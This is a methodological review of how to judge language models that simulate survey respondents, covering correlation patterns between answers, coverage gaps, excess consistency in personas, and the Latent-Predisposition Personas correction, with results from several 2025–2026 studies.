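The size of a correlation can also mislead when researchers compare old and new instruments. In the undated manuscript *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues used 675 variants of 25 models to predict how quickly 802,070 people in Britain and the United States sorted names and words in an Implicit Association Test. For the language models, they measured distances between fixed token embeddings, without a prompt or persona.

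Llama 2 7B had the strongest correlation with response times, at .659. The best word2vec model, trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles, reached .597 with vectors of only 100 numbers. But word2vec models took nine of the top ten places when models were ranked by how much they improved a prediction that already included word length, word frequency and country. A web corpus of two billion words gave worse results on average than the subtitles, despite being ten times as large.

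These are absolute correlations, and the language models' correlations had the wrong sign. People should respond faster to words that are closer together in a model, as they did with most of the older models. With the language models and GloVe, they responded more slowly to closer words. GloVe involves no training on human feedback, so attempts to remove bias from the language models can't be the whole explanation.

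Porshnev and colleagues point out that the test mixes names and common nouns. People respond faster to names such as "Rebecca" than to nouns such as "business", and the language models' distances also differ sharply between the two. A model could therefore predict response times well without containing any association between gender and careers. This is a good reason to distrust the .659, but it doesn't explain the sign. Porshnev and colleagues report that names have smaller distances as well as faster responses, which should make the correlation positive.

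Splitting the participants into two random halves gave almost identical results. This shows that the response times are reliable, but both halves sorted the same few names and nouns. Testing new words, and analysing names and nouns separately, would show whether any of these models had captured the stereotype.

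## Testing whether survey answers are related as they are among people

Suppose ten people are asked about two policies, and each policy has five supporters. Three people back both policies, three back neither, two back only the first, and two back only the second. The correlation between the two answers is .2. In a simulation of the same ten people, five back both policies and five back neither, so the correlation is 1. The marginal distributions are identical, so the simulation would get a perfect score on any measure that treats each question separately.

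Most scores used to judge simulated respondents, including the total variation and Wasserstein distances, treat each question separately. To detect errors in how answers to different questions are related, researchers need to compare those relationships in simulated and human responses.

### Comparing two tables of correlations

1. Choose questions with ordered answers, and code them so that a high number means the same thing for real and simulated respondents.
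2. Correlate every pair of questions across the real respondents. With 68 questions, this gives 2,278 correlations.
3. Do the same for the simulated respondents.
4. Correlate the two lists of correlations. This compares their pattern, meaning which pairs of questions are related more or less strongly than others.
5. Compute the root mean square error, the typical gap between a real correlation and its simulated counterpart. This compares their size.
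6. Set a floor by shuffling each question's answers among the real respondents, which destroys the relations between questions, and scoring the result.
7. Set a ceiling by splitting the real respondents into two random halves and scoring one half against the other.

The fourth and fifth steps can give conflicting results. If three real correlations are .1, .2 and .3, and the simulated ones are .3, .6 and .9, the pattern correlation is 1, but the root mean square error is .43, larger than any of the real correlations. Errors of this kind are common. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, for example, found that answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in simulated samples as in human ones.

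*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) proposed a "self-correlation distance" for checking whether a model's answers to different questions are related as people's are. Two common scores that treat questions as independent, the mean squared distance and the KL divergence, agreed only weakly with each other.

The ceiling matters because correlations from small samples are noisy. If *V* is the variance of the true correlations across pairs of questions, two samples of *n* people from the same population should have a pattern correlation of roughly

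$$\frac{V}{V+1/n}$$

If the true correlations between survey answers have a standard deviation of .16, the correlations measured in two samples of 1,000 people would correlate with each other at .96, but those from two samples of 100 would correlate at only .72. A simulation should therefore be compared with a human sample of the same size.

By the same arithmetic, if a simulated sample of 100 doubled every true correlation, noise would matter less, and the sample's expected match with a real sample of 100 would rise from .72 to .81. A simulation that exaggerates every relation can therefore get a higher pattern score than a second sample of real people, which is a strong reason to report the size of the correlations as well as their pattern.

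### Dimensions and measurement invariance

Two numbers measure how far answers reduce to a single underlying contrast, such as left against right. The first is the share of variance on the first component, the combination of questions that accounts for the most variation. For two questions with a positive correlation *r*, this share is (1 + *r*)/2, or 60% for the ten people and 100% for their simulation.

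The second is the effective number of dimensions. One common definition, for *Q* questions, is

$$D=\frac{Q}{1+(Q-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where the last term is the average squared correlation between different questions. *D* is 1.92 for the ten people and 1 for the simulation, in which knowing one answer gives away the other. Noise lowers *D*, so samples should be the same size here too. Even 68 completely unrelated questions would appear to have only about 41 dimensions in a sample of 100.

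Measurement invariance is a stricter requirement. Survey researchers often use several questions to measure one underlying trait, such as engagement at work, and assume that each answer *x* depends on the trait *f* in this way:

$$x_i=\nu_i+\lambda_i f+e_i$$

Here *ν<sub>i</sub>* is the starting level for question *i*, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is everything else that affects the answer. Configural invariance means the same questions measure the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires each question's *λ* to be equal across the groups, and scalar invariance further requires each question's *ν* to be equal. Without scalar invariance, a difference in average scores might come from the questions rather than the trait. *Position* (2025), which criticises the use of human tests on AI, treats invariance as a precondition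 for comparing people's scores with a model's.

Researchers test measurement invariance by fitting models with more and more parameters held equal across groups and checking whether the fit gets much worse. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this for simulated men and women. A standard fit index was .954 for the configural model, .953 for the metric model and .932 for the scalar model. A common rule treats a drop of more than .01 as a failure, so only the first two levels clearly held. This result provides little evidence of realism because both groups were simulated, and a model that caricatured men and women in the same way would also pass. Validating a simulation requires comparing a simulated group with real people.

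### Ten group averages

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared real World Values Survey respondents with groups simulated in two ways, by persona prompting and by the OpinionGPT adapters, which were trained on Reddit forums. Both methods used Phi-3 Mini, a small model. The ten groups were the ones the adapters cover, excluding teenagers. For each group, the model answered each of 193 questions 500 times.

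Fine-tuning matched the marginal distributions better than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups. Ignoring invalid responses, persona prompting gave the same answer all 500 times for 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, compared with 25 for the fine-tuned model, OpinionGPT. However, OpinionGPT often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey found.

The results for correlations were much worse. The topic columns first combine the questions into 12 broad subjects, such as religious values and trust.

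| | Questions: pattern | Questions: error | Topics: pattern | Topics: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | .090 | .638 | -.018 | .718 |
| Persona prompt | .158 | .679 | .240 | .676 |
| Floor (shuffled) | -.004 | .849 | .001 | .914 |
| Ceiling (split sample) | .999 | .006 | .997 | .011 |

Persona prompting reproduced the pattern slightly better, although fine-tuning had the smaller error on individual questions. Neither came anywhere near the ceiling.

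The gap from the floor makes both methods look better than they are, because a table filled with zeros would not have done much worse. Shuffling ten values leaves chance correlations with a variance of 1/9. Subtracting this from the floor's squared error (.849² = .72) leaves .61, so the real correlations had a typical size of √.61, or .78. A table of zeros would have had an error of about the same size.

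For each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, the study computed an average for each of ten groups, then correlated these averages across the groups. The real correlations were so large because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Correlations between group averages can even have the opposite sign from correlations among individuals, as Robinson's census example showed. The study could not test how answers were related among individuals, because the model had answered each question separately and no simulated person gave more than one answer.

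The comparison between the two methods is also less certain than the narrow published confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals come from resampling the model's answers and not the groups. The study used ten groups that overlap, so that a German woman counts as both a German and a woman, and they provide little information about how the methods would rank on other groups. Reversing the order of the options also moved Phi-3 Mini's average answer by about a fifth of the scale, and the study could only balance this out by reversing the order in half of the prompts. The results demonstrate the test well and give reason for caution about this model, but they are not an estimate of how larger models perform.

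### The same averages with different people

A correlation among group averages stays the same if the members of each group swap their answers to one question. Suppose the ten people in the opening example all belong to one group. Half of them support each policy whether the correlation between their answers is .2 or 1, so the group's two averages are the same in both cases.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proved this in general and demonstrated it with artificial respondents. They drew each answer at random from a group's real marginal distribution, independently of the other answers. On the World Values Survey, these respondents scored .994 on the pattern test for group averages, against a ceiling of .995. Kumagae and Kaneko do not call this a flaw in the test, which does measure relations among groups, but a high score is no evidence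 that any simulated person resembles a real one.

They proposed a measure that does compare people:

1. Treat each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point.
2. For each real person, find the distance to the nearest simulated respondent.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people the simulation represents worst.
4. Divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person.

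A "respondent coverage gap" of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean some real people have no close simulated counterpart. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on American respondents, in hundreds of groups defined by up to eight attributes. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

They also fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that doesn't use a language model. It converts the real answers to each question into scores on a bell curve and estimates the correlations between these scores. It then draws new sets of scores with the same correlations and converts each set into the answers of one simulated respondent. The simulated respondents therefore have approximately the right distribution of answers to each question and the right correlations between pairs of questions.

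| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent random answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Language models, marginals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than independent random answers. Some gave answers clustered around those of typical people and missed the rest. Others, on the election survey, produced combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's. Adding simulated respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 for every 100 real people, the three models tested at that scale still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Larger models and longer answer histories brought some gaps close to or slightly below those of random answers, but never below the copula's.

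The last row shows that the models captured some real relations among opinions. After Kumagae and Kaneko corrected each question's distribution to match the human one, the main remaining difference from random answers was how the answers were related, and the language models now did better than random. They came 7% to 45% of the way from random answers to the copula, depending on the model and the survey.

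The random answers and the copula have a large advantage because both use real answers from the group they imitate. Fitting them to a separate sample from the same group barely changed the ranking, but a researcher simulating a group that nobody has surveyed would have no sample to fit them to.

### A psychometric audit

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has long-established tests of whether answers behave like measurements of a trait. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) applied these tests to 37 language models, using as a benchmark 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their performance, their engagement and changes at work. For each of 100 of these employees, each model received eleven details, such as age, position and sector, and answered all 68 questions in one reply.

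An overall score combined the pattern of correlations, the distributions of answers, a scale's internal consistency, differences between demographic groups, and one indirect effect, in which attitudes to change affect performance through engagement.

| | Pattern of correlations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 real people | .92 | .89 |
| Gaussian copula, fitted to the other 163 people | .81 | .82 |
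| MiniMax M3, the best model overall | .76 | .81 |
| MiniMax M2.7, the best model on correlations | .81 | .81 |
| Median language model | .74 | .71 |
| Independent random answers | .01 | .44 |

The copula, which uses no language model, matched the best simulated respondents. It was fitted to answers from 163 employees, while the language models needed no real answers, which can be read in their favour. But the median model was clearly worse, and identifying the best of the 37 models would have required real answers. Fitting a copula to answers from 163 people takes seconds.

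The pattern scores here are far higher than those in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, but the tasks are very different. In the audit, whole blocks of questions measure one trait, so a model can predict many of the correlations from the wording. The models reliably reproduced this block structure but blurred the distinctions within it. In one standard check, a pair of scales fails if the two correlate so strongly that they no longer measure different things. Among the real employees, 33% of the tested pairs failed, compared with an average of 67% in the models' samples.

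Such errors would matter in research. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was .16 among the employees, but the median across the models was .42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects that were not significant among the employees and found four of them significant in the models' pooled answers. When they used each model's simulated respondents to build a formula for predicting performance, 20 of the 37 formulas predicted real employees' performance less accurately than guessing the average.

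The audit also shows why a similarity score should be compared with the score expected by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the values of *λ* for real and simulated respondents using Tucker's φ, the cosine similarity between two lists of such values. The average was .86 for the engagement questionnaire and .83 for the performance one. After they shuffled the question labels, engagement still scored .76, but performance scored only .37. The simulated respondents therefore reproduced the performance structure much more convincingly, while ten language models did no better than chance on engagement. A formal test of measurement invariance failed because the statistical models it requires could not be fitted reliably to so small a sample.

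#### How well would other people do?

The ceiling in that table uses the same people twice, since the 100 employees are also among the 263 in the benchmark. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with 47 language models, scored the models against the 100 employees alone. A second sample of 100 real employees, scored the same way, averaged .79 overall, and eight models scored higher. On the pattern of correlations, the second human sample scored .73 and the best models .78.

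This doesn't show that the models answered more like people than real people did, because a second sample of 100 has a lot of sampling noise and exaggerated correlations can raise the pattern score, as shown above. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that their overall score can't distinguish the best models from real people at this sample size, though more detailed tests still can. In the first audit, a simple classifier distinguished simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly for every language model, but not for the copula.

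The latest release scored lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and higher in none, counting only differences larger than chance would explain. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest overall score of the 47 models, at .51. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so the tests don't show how well they could do with more. The tests also relied on one small workplace survey, whose respondents were 76% women, so they can't establish how well the models would simulate political opinion.

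#### Answers drawn one at a time

The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared ways of turning these probabilities into simulated respondents. Drawing each answer at random gave much more realistic distributions than rounding the average to the nearest option, but it weakened the pattern of correlations for every model, and by more than half for seven of them.

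If a program draws each answer independently for people with the same profile, the answers are uncorrelated within each profile group. In the earlier example, where groups explain 4% of the variance in each answer, Robinson's equation then limits the correlation between the answers to at most .04, however good the probabilities are. Profiles usually explain little. In this survey, a statistical model predicted individual answers only 1% better with profiles than without them.

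To reproduce constraint, the model needs a simulated person's earlier answers when it generates the next one. Kumagae and Kaneko's results support this, since including the full history of answers reduced the coverage gap for all six models on both surveys.

### Predicting one attitude from another

Language models do much better when they predict how two attitudes are related than when they simulate a sample. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of topics. They then gave GPT-4o one statement with an answer, such as "strongly agree", and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for every ordered pair of statements and all five possible answers, then used the five predictions for each pair to compute a correlation.

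The pattern of these correlations matched the human pattern at .77. The figure was still .72 for statements with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o wasn't simply matching similar wording. Among people, for example, wanting the government to prioritise climate change correlated at .58 with thinking that more guns are bad for society, though the two statements are about different subjects.

However, GPT-4o's correlations were too extreme. Many were close to 1 or -1, while the human ones ranged from -.65 to .76. The study's design probably explains much of this. Suppose the given answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The predictions vary less than the given answers, but the correlation is still .95 because the points lie close to a straight line. Correlations among people are lower because many people depart from the typical pattern, and a single best guess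 for each answer leaves those people out. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o had learned which attitudes go together, but weak evidence about how strongly it links them.

Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict individuals' answers from several of their other answers. Given answers to the eight most similar statements, GPT-4o was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a random forest, a statistical method trained on the survey itself. Chance was 29.4%, so GPT-4o achieved 78% of the random forest's improvement over chance without training on these respondents. With eight dissimilar statements, accuracy fell to 41.9% for GPT-4o and 45.5% for the random forest, but the share was again 78%.

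Some opinions are also easier to predict than others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models from three families predicted attitudes well when they were closely tied to party loyalty, and poorly when they were only weakly related to people's other opinions. A random forest had the same difficulty, so part of the limit comes from how loosely people's opinions are connected. A realistic simulation has to keep those connections loose, but using the best guess for each person makes them tighter than they are among real people.

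## Why simulated groups are too consistent, and attempted corrections

Simulated respondents' opinions are usually more consistent with each other than real people's are. A simulated Republican who opposes a climate policy will probably also take the standard Republican position on taxes, guns and veterans' health care, while a real one often departs from it on at least one issue.

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's answer to any question is the sum of a group factor *g*, which is the same for every question, and an individual part *e*, which is unrelated from one question to the next. Two answers then correlate at

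$$r=\frac{\operatorname{var}(g)}{\operatorname{var}(g)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

If the group factor has a variance of 1 and the individual part a variance of 4, the correlation is 1/5, or .2. If a simulation keeps the group factor but cuts the individual variance to .25, the correlation rises to 1/1.25, or .8. The groups are as far apart as before, but members of the same group differ much less from each other.

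Exaggerating the group factor also raises the correlation, and language models tend to make both errors.

### How loosely people's opinions are connected

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected, and that ideologically consistent opinions are found mostly among people who follow politics closely. Ma and Powell give the example of gun control and reproductive rights, which have no obvious connection. People who follow politics learn which positions usually go together, while others form their views issue by issue.

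Loosely connected opinions can still be stable. Researchers measure stability by test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) analysed a survey that asked Americans the same political questions ten days apart. Reliability was .75 for independents and .65 for strong partisans, so the people with the weakest party ties were not answering at random. A realistic simulated person therefore needs opinions that depart from the party line and stay the same when the question is repeated.

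### Evidence of excess consistency

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint, or how strongly answers to different questions are correlated, by the share of variance on the first principal component and by a score based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. Simulated respondents were substantially more constrained than real ones on both measures. For two questions with correlation *r*, the determinant is 1 - *r*², so it falls from .96 to .36 as the correlation rises from .2 to .8.

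Barrie and Cerina then controlled for the demographic traits used in the personas. This reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, as expected from the formula if the persona supplies most of the group factor. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and missed some secondary patterns. Adding random individual variation could weaken the main dimension but not supply the missing patterns.

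In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 facts about one participant, including 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature or following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion, each in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust an answer to match its earlier ones.

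| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Typical correlation between two answers | .20 | .38 | .36 |
| Variance the profile explains | .192 | .617 | .468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | .808 | .255 | .147 |

The typical correlations are calculated from the number of dimensions, using the formula for *D* given earlier. The last two rows are scaled so that the variance of people's answers is 1. The profile explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's, and the individual part was less than a third as large in the models' answers as in people's.

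Some of the difference in dimensions comes from noise in people's answers, because random error weakens correlations and so raises the number of dimensions. Suchecki and Florès corrected for measurement error when they compared how much the profile explains, but not when they compared dimensions. If each human answer had a reliability of .7, removing the error would raise the typical human correlation to .28 and lower the number of dimensions to about 7.1. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, so its answers had little noise. It would still be too consistent, but its shortfall in dimensions would be less than half as large.

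The models also often relied most on the personal value closest in meaning to the question, whereas the most informative fact about people's answers was often their country. How much a person cared about nature accounted for 62% of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers. The importance a person placed on understanding different people was among the three most predictive facts for GPT-5-mini's answers to eight of the 15 questions. If one value influences that many answers, they will tend to be correlated. The prompt may have encouraged the models to rely on values, because it always listed them immediately before the question.

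When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential facts for each question from the profile given to GPT-5-mini, the profile explained only about half as much variance as before. But the model's answers did not become more varied, and the share of simulated respondents who gave the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

Bang and colleagues used three American surveys to measure the excess correlation between unrelated issues mentioned earlier, which was 1.6 to 4.6 times the human level. They described each respondent to the models by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared answers on issues such as climate policy and veterans' care. Party also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's.

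GPT-6.1 Sol, tested on one of the surveys, was the most extreme. It made the gap between the parties 2.23 times as wide as the real one and reduced the spread within each party to 0.41 times its real size. Suppose party explains 10% of the variance among people. Widening the gap alone would raise this to 36%, and narrowing the spread alone would raise it to 40%. Together, they would raise it to 77%, which is 7.7 times the original share and close to the 7.6-fold increase that Bang and colleagues found.

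The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, while the two open models answered each question separately. Some of the difference may come from this procedure, because a model that has its earlier answers in context can make later ones consistent with them.

### Why adding noise is a poor correction

The obvious remedy is to make simulated people more varied, but variation can be stable or random. Let *G* be the variance of the group factor, *S* the variance of stable individual differences and *N* the variance of noise, which changes every time someone answers. Then

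$$r=\frac{G}{G+S+N},\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{G+S}{G+S+N}$$

| | *G* | *S* | *N* | Correlation between questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 1 | .2 | .8 |
| Simulated respondents | 1 | 0 | .25 | .8 | .8 |
| The same, with added noise | 1 | 0 | 4 | .2 | .2 |

The noisy simulation has the correct correlation, but its members' answers change constantly. Without stable individual differences, the formulas for correlation and reliability are identical, so noise lowers both by the same amount.

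Bang and colleagues tested three common remedies: a higher temperature, an instruction to remember that real people hold mixed views, and a backstory about the person's life. They then adjusted every method's answers to match the real percentages within each party, so the remaining differences were in how the answers related to each other and how stable they were. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on the survey with the ten-day retest. The typical error is the root mean square error defined earlier, over all 91 pairs of questions.

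| | Typical error | Reliability, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | .12 | 1.00 |
| Demographic profile | .17 | .52 |
| Profile, higher temperature | .16 | .34 |
| Profile, diversity instruction | .16 | .44 |
| Profile, life-story backstory | .15 | .43 |
| Profile, made consistent | .27 | .94 |
| Life-story backstory, made consistent | .24 | .99 |

The remedies appear to help slightly when judged by the error column alone, but reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level across all the methods of this kind that Bang and colleagues tried on Qwen. When they made the personas answer consistently by raising the probability of each persona's most likely answers, the correlation error rose well above that of the original profile.

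Low reliability would mislead anyone simulating a survey that questions the same people twice. Over ten days, real respondents crossed the scale's midpoint on 8.1% of questions. Qwen's personas did so on 14.9% to 18.1%, and a researcher could mistake these changes for a real shift in opinion.

The remedies failed differently on Gemma 4 26B. Apart from one backstory method, they left reliability close to the human level, but answers on unrelated issues were still 1.7 to 2.0 times as correlated as they are among people. A program that drew each answer at random from the party's real distribution of answers, without a language model, matched the human correlations better than Gemma's demographic personas did on all three surveys.

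Asking the same persona again doesn't restore individual differences either. Suchecki and Florès asked 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas each question three times. The variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the variance among people that their profiles don't explain. Even if it were larger, it would be noise rather than stable differences between individuals. The noise in PSII, the identity-injection method, has the same problem unless it stays fixed for each simulated person.

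### Latent-Predisposition Personas

Bang and colleagues propose a method that adds stable differences instead. Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP) works as follows:

1. Describe a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.
2. Assign a level of political engagement at random: high for 25% of people, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
3. Choose at random how important each of six values is to the person, including tradition, security and personal success.
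4. For each issue, choose at random whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than others with the same general politics. Highly engaged people never differ. People with medium engagement differ on about half of issues, and those with low engagement on about four-fifths.
5. Write all of this into the prompt, ask each question, and read the model's probability for each option.
6. Sharpen the probabilities so that the person answers consistently. At the setting Bang and colleagues chose, a split of 60% to 40% becomes about 94% to 6%.
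7. Adjust the answers to match the real percentages for the whole population or within each party, while keeping the simulated people in the same order on each question.

One of the resulting personas is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. In the prompt, he is compared with people who share his general politics, and is noticeably more conservative on taxes and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. These differences stay in the prompt whenever the model answers as him, so they contribute to *S* rather than *N*.

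On Qwen, LPP reached 95% of human reliability with a typical correlation error of .18. The other methods had errors of at least .23 when made similarly consistent. When the question was repeated, 7.4% of LPP's answers changed sides, which is close to the human figure.

Bang and colleagues also compared the methods at 90% of human reliability, using two open models and three surveys. LPP had the lowest error in all six combinations. It removed 18% to 66% of the difference in error between the best alternative and a second human sample. The smallest gain is uncertain, since LPP had the lowest error in only 76% of resamples for that combination.

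Replacing the political differences and values with hobbies and daily routines raised the error substantially, so prompt length does not explain the improvement. Removing only the differences on particular issues also raised the error. But on Qwen, most of the improvement remained when Bang and colleagues left these differences out of the prompt and instead shifted each persona's answer probabilities by a fixed random amount. For that model, the gain came mostly from stable variation between personas rather than from any insight into how people's values shape their politics. On Gemma, the shifts barely helped, so the prompt itself mattered.

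The remaining problems limit what LPP can be used for:

- The prompt has to name every issue. When Bang and colleagues described a person's differences on only three of five issues, the other two remained about as strongly correlated with the rest as under an ordinary persona.
- GPT-6.1 Sol applied each difference to every question on an issue, which made correlations within issues 2.05 times as strong as among people. After adjustment to each party's real percentages, the simple diversity instruction had a lower error.
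- LPP personas still overreact to how a question is presented. News stories that framed an issue in a particular way moved real opinions by .10 standard deviations on average. They moved Qwen's ordinary personas by .64 and its LPP personas by .39 to .48.

LPP also needs published poll results for the population it simulates. Bang and colleagues tested it only on American political surveys, where party is the main division. Someone studying a group with no comparable division would have to decide what its members differ from, and by how much.

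LPP also invents the differences between individuals at random, so it can make a simulated population more realistic without giving any simulated person the opinions of the real person with the same profile. These random differences can't show which Democrats are conservative on taxes, or what else those Democrats tend to believe.

### How much could a profile determine?

A demographic profile cannot fully determine a person's answers. In the European Social Survey, 31 facts about a person explained 19.2% of the variance in answers on average, and no more than 26.7% for any question. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements on many language tasks. Adding these variables to a prompt had little effect when they explained little of the variance.

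Some of the unexplained variance is noise that no description could predict. If the European answers had a reliability of .7, 70% of their variance would be stable. The profile of 31 facts would account for 19.2/70, or 27%, of that stable variance, leaving almost three-quarters of the lasting differences between people unexplained.

This creates a conflict between predicting a person and simulating one. In the earlier example, the group factor has variance 1 and the individual part has variance 4. The best prediction for each member is the group's average answer, which has an average squared error of 4. Drawing a realistic member of the group at random instead doubles the error to 8, because the real and simulated people vary independently around the average, each with variance 4. A benchmark of individual accuracy will therefore score the group average higher, even though a population of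 such answers has no individual variation and its opinions are perfectly correlated.

The same reasoning applies to the European results, where the models' answers correlated with those of the matching real person at .28 for Gemini and .26 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès compare these figures with .44, the result of a regression fitted to people's answers using the same profile. The regression is the right comparison for a model meant to predict individuals, and both models fall well short of it. But if the profile explains 19.2% of the variance, two real people with the same profile would correlate at only .19, so a perfectly realistic simulation would have scored lower than either model.

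Suchecki and Florès also found that, once they removed each model's average error on a question, its answers were usually closer than the real person's to the expected answer for the profile. That is an easy standard to meet, because real people vary so widely around the expected answer. Their evidence is stronger on how tightly the profile controls a model's answers than on how accurately the model predicts the typical one. (Florès founded a company that sells synthetic survey samples, although the findings argue against using them as stand-ins for individuals.)

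More information about a person might raise the limit, but the evidence is mixed. Suchecki and Florès cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which models received each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The models' predictions were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% when they had only demographics. Interviews have been more useful. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* cites a study in which models given two-hour interviews reached 85% accuracy relative to people's own consistency. This figure is the models' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a second occasion, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, 68% of the predictions would be correct.

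A fair benchmark for simulated populations should therefore test whether the answers are accurate and whether profiles explain as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's answers. Chen and colleagues likewise treat testing for excessive dependence on demographics as basic to validity rather than as a minor robustness check.

A simulation also needs to be compared with a simpler method that has the same information. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports correlations of about .70 to .73, but acknowledges that they are hard to judge without such a comparison. If the model receives only a profile and published percentages for each party, a suitable baseline is a program that draws answers at random from those percentages. If the researcher has individual survey records, the baseline should be a regression for predicting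 individuals' answers, or a copula like the one Kumagae and Kaneko used for generating a population.
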